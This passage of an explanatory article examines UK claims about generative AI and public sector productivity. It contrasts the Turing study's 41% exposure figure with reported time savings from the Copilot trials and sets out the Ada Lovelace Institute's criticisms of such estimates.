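Bright described himself to Futurescot as "bullishly pro-automation", though not for every decision. His main example was adult social care, where AI can turn a recorded interview into a draft of the legally required report. This use of generative AI is in local government, so the 143 million transactions don't include it. He also feared that public bodies would squander the savings by asking for more. If AI makes it quick to write a 1,000-word report, he said, a manager may start asking for 5,000 words.

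## From work that AI could assist to time actually saved

Straub and colleagues had to infer officials' work from web pages, but for the 2025 working-time study, Hashem and colleagues had diaries in which public sector workers recorded what they did. They used these to estimate that generative AI could support about 41% of public sector working time. The estimate measures time spent on work AI could help with, but the government and several news outlets soon presented parts of it as time AI would save.

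### What the 41% measures

The diaries came from the Office for National Statistics survey of February 2024. The statisticians approached 4,774 people, and about 40% of them returned a total of 3,005 usable diaries. Participants chose two working days out of eight and recorded their main activity in each ten-minute period, which gives a better record than a guess about a typical week. But the survey was a pilot, some participants had volunteered through their employer, and participants could avoid recording an unusually hectic day by choosing another.

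Hashem and colleagues scored the exposure of 91 activities from 0 to 1 and weighted each score by the time people spent on the activity. According to Werner (2025), in *Report Finds Generative AI Could Support 41% of Public Sector Work*, they took account of how complex an activity is, how much it involves dealing with people and how much errors matter. Education was highest at 49%. Healthcare was lowest at 33%, largely because so much of the work depends on personal contact. The figure was 38% for frontline staff and 46% for everyone else.

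The Turing team rated how far AI could shorten an activity by adapting the scoring rules from *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), in which Tyna Eloundou and colleagues rated the tasks of American occupations. In that paper, a task counts as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it takes without lowering the quality. The UK Statistics Authority's description of the Turing scores includes no such threshold. A score of 0.75 therefore suggests that AI could shorten an activity considerably, but not that it would cut the time by 75%.

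Figures of this kind depend heavily on the threshold used. *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (2025), which adapts the same rules for British jobs, counts a task as exposed if AI would save at least 25% of the time it takes with existing tools. A task that AI would shorten by a third is therefore exposed on that index but not in the original paper.

The 41% also seems to be an average of partial scores. The researchers put lesson planning at up to 75%, which suggests that a single activity can be partly exposed. If so, two different workforces could both score 41%. In one, staff spend 41% of their time on activities that score 1 and the rest on activities that score 0, so it is obvious where to start using AI. In the other, every activity scores 0.41, and AI might help a little with everything.

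Hashem and colleagues meant the scores as a guide to where generative AI might be worth trying. They urged caution about using it for decisions that affect people's liberty or wellbeing, or with sensitive data. For the same official review, the Turing team worked with the Department for Transport on two tools, a chatbot for questions about recruitment and a system for finding policy documents. The plan was to measure the productivity gains from tools like these, which could not be measured from the scores alone.

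### From "could support" to "could save"

On the day the study came out, UK government officials wrote in a press release, *Landmark government trial shows AI could save civil servants nearly 2 weeks*, that AI could support "up to 41% of tasks" across the public sector. The study's figure was a share of time, which can differ widely from a share of tasks. Suppose a teacher spends five hours in the classroom and ten minutes on each of nine administrative jobs. If AI can help with all nine jobs but not with the teaching, it can support 90% of her tasks but only 23% of her time.

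As examples, the officials wrote that teachers spend nearly 100 minutes a day on lesson planning, of which AI could support up to 75%, and that civil servants spend around 30 minutes on emails, where AI "could cut this effort by over 70%". The first example keeps to the study's language, but the second treats work that AI could support as time saved. Journalists then turned the first into a time saving too. Government Technology reported in *AI could save civil servants two weeks each year* that teachers "could save up to 75 per cent" of their planning time. Computer Weekly reported that civil servants who used AI for first drafts would cut their email time by 70%.

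Not everyone made this change. Government Transformation's *Government trial shows AI use saves civil servants two weeks per year* rounds the figure to 40% and applies it to "activities", but still describes these as activities that AI could support. AOC, the Catalan government's digital agency, wrote that AI could optimise or improve 41% of the time, but that this does not mean replacing people.

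An example shows how much can happen between work being exposed to AI and time being saved. It starts from the government's figures for lesson planning, and the other numbers are invented.

- Of 100 minutes of planning, 75 are exposed.
- The teacher uses AI for work that would have taken 60 of those minutes. She prefers to do the rest herself.
- Writing her request and getting a usable draft takes 20 minutes, which puts her 40 minutes ahead.
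- Checking and correcting the draft takes 25 minutes, so she has saved 15.

She has saved 15% of her planning time, although AI could support 75% of it. If the checking had taken 40 minutes, she would have saved nothing. If a better model had produced drafts that took only 10 minutes to check, she would have saved 30 minutes.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body that studies the social effects of data and AI, interviewed social workers who used AI to transcribe their conversations. The time they spent checking the transcripts varied significantly, according to *Measuring up* (Parker, 2026).

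### What the Copilot trials found

The government's press release was mainly about a trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) covers 20,000 government employees who had the tool from 30 September to 31 December 2024. On average, they reported saving 26 minutes a day.

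On the working hours that Straub and colleagues assumed, 26 minutes is about 6% of a civil servant's day, while 41% would be about three hours. The 41% would therefore have been far too high as a forecast of time saved.

The headline figure of "nearly 2 weeks" saved a year is too low. The government also said that the savings equalled 1,130 full working years, or 5.7% of the time of 20,000 people. A full-time employee works 46.5 weeks a year, so 5.7% is more than two and a half weeks.

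A more serious problem is that participants estimated the 26 minutes themselves. They had to imagine how long their work would have taken without Copilot, and people can get this badly wrong. In an experiment run by the research organisation METR in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but afterwards believed the tools had made them 20% faster.

The Department for Business and Trade examined its own Copilot pilot more closely. It gave out 1,000 licences from October to December 2024, about 70% of them to volunteers and the rest to randomly chosen staff. The evaluators used diaries, interviews and observed exercises (TechRepublic, *Microsoft Copilot Study in UK*). Most users saved a little time, with the largest savings on written work, but some other tasks took longer with Copilot (Civil Service World, *Copilot*, 2025). Staff made slides more than seven minutes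 faster on average, but the slides were worse and needed correcting (Computing, *UK government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot reveals no clear productivity boost*).

The evaluators found no evidence that the time savings had led to higher productivity, and colleagues without Copilot had not noticed any improvement in those who had it. This is weaker evidence against a productivity gain than it may seem, because the evaluation was not designed to show what would have happened without the tool, and only about 300 participants agreed to let the department analyse their data. A few minutes saved here and there would also be hard to see in a department's output after three months.

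The Department for Work and Pensions got a more favourable result from its six-month trial, which ended in March 2025. Markson (2026) reports in *Copilot trial* that 3,549 staff saved an average of 19 minutes a day and that 73% said their work had improved. Most worked in central offices, so the result is weak evidence about the jobcentre staff who deal with claimants.

The largest claims of time saved deserve the most suspicion. Office Watch's *Copilot Saves “43 Minutes a Day”?* relays a report in the magazine *Private Eye* that a UK government department announced a saving of 43 minutes a day in October 2025, but that a document released under freedom of information law apparently put it at 12. That account is third-hand, but the gap shows how much a claimed saving can depend on which number a department chooses to announce.

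Researchers measured performance directly in four broad kinds of work for the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. People who had to interpret information for others took 42% less time with AI, and the points they scored per minute roughly doubled, but the quality of their work did not improve. In two other kinds of work, AI improved quality but saved no time. It raised the quality of technical specifications, for example, by 23%. For organising and prioritising work, AI made no significant difference on any measure. These were not tests of public service jobs, but they suggest that an average number of minutes saved hides large differences between tasks, and that a study of time alone would miss some of the benefits.

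All three departmental trials ran between September 2024 and March 2025 and tested a single product. ChatGPT was still the most widely used tool in the survey by Esnaashari and colleagues. Models have improved greatly since then. Cohere (2026), an AI company, similarly points out that exposure scores describe particular AI systems at a particular moment. Today's models can take on longer pieces of work and probably need less correction, so both exposure and savings are likely to be higher now than in these studies. How much higher is uncertain, because a better model does not by itself connect two hospital databases or remove a social worker's duty to check a report.

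### The Ada Lovelace Institute's objections

In May 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute published a briefing by Sumedha Deshmukh and Matt Davies on how to judge claims about AI and public sector productivity. Deshmukh and Davies describe weaknesses they found across the research. Parker, an associate director of the institute, writes that the briefing is not meant to single out particular studies. Some of its objections apply well to the Turing studies and others hardly at all.

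One objection is that researchers rely on people's own estimates of the time they have saved, sometimes without letting them answer that a task took longer. The 26-minute figure and both Turing surveys rest on such estimates, and the question that Bright and colleagues asked about administrative time did not let people answer that it had increased. The objection does not apply to the transactions paper or the working-time study, because their researchers asked nobody to estimate a saving. The diaries are self-reported too, but it is much easier to write down what you did today than to judge how long it would have taken without AI.

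Deshmukh and Davies also criticise researchers who rate tasks without involving the people who do them. This criticism fits the transactions paper but is only half true of the working-time study, where workers recorded their activities and how long each took. The UK Statistics Authority describes the scoring as the Turing team's work and mentions no role in it for the workers. A midwife who knows that her notes may end up in court might have given "recording medical notes" a lower score than a researcher would.

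Digital Watch's *AI productivity claims need stronger scrutiny according to Ada Lovelace Institute’s findings* raises a related worry that some researchers use language models to judge what language models can do. *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* does this, as does the study of civil service job adverts by Ledingham and colleagues, but Straub and colleagues classified their tasks themselves.

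The institute's criticism about costs applies to all four Turing studies. Werner notes that Hashem and colleagues did not assess the financial cost of using AI, and the calculation of one minute saved per transaction leaves out the cost of building or running the software. The omission matters least where workers use free tools they choose themselves, and much more for an automated government service, which someone has to build, connect to old computer systems and maintain. A department might spend more on the system than the saved minutes are worth.

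The institute's last main complaint is that researchers count minutes and neglect the quality of the service. None of the four Turing studies measured whether patients, pupils or claimants were better off. The two later ones gave quality some attention. Hashem and colleagues considered the consequences of errors when they scored activities. Esnaashari and colleagues found that 45% of users worried about the accuracy of generative AI's output, and they advised employers to track workload and wellbeing as well as efficiency.

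In Parker's example, social workers hoped that less paperwork would leave more time for the people they look after, but some managers implied that they might raise caseloads instead. Larger caseloads could look like a productivity gain at first, but if they drove experienced staff out of the profession or made the work less safe, productivity could end up lower than before.

Markson (2026), in *Public sector AI productivity claims 'require more robust evidence'*, reports other objections, about industry influence and the lack of long-term research. The objection about industry influence does not fit the 2024 papers, since the Turing programme took only public money. It applies more easily to the Copilot announcement, in which the government quoted the chief executive of Microsoft UK praising the results. The objection about long-term research applies partly to the Turing surveys, because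 the researchers repeated their questions after sixteen months but did not follow the same people.

### The £45 billion estimate

Deshmukh and Davies warn that a single estimate can contribute to decisions to spend billions. The one with the most money attached is the government's own figure of £45 billion a year, which, according to Parker, helped to inform the commitment to AI in the 2025 Spending Review. It came from the government's internal analysis and not from the Turing papers, although the press release on the Copilot trial mentions it shortly after the 41%. It has three parts:

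- £36 billion from simplifying and automating the delivery of services
- £4 billion from moving services to cheaper online channels
- £6 billion from using digital tools to reduce fraud and error

The parts add up to £46 billion rather than the stated total, presumably because of rounding. Almost four fifths of the total depends on simplifying and automating work, so the doubts raised in the transactions paper about automating routine tasks apply here too.

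Only some of the £45 billion would be money the government could spend elsewhere, because the total combines savings with productivity benefits. If a civil servant finishes her emails 26 minutes early, her department still pays her the same salary. The department saves money only if it eventually employs fewer people. Otherwise, the benefit depends on what she does with the 26 minutes. The government said staff would use the time for "higher-value tasks, innovation or public service impact".
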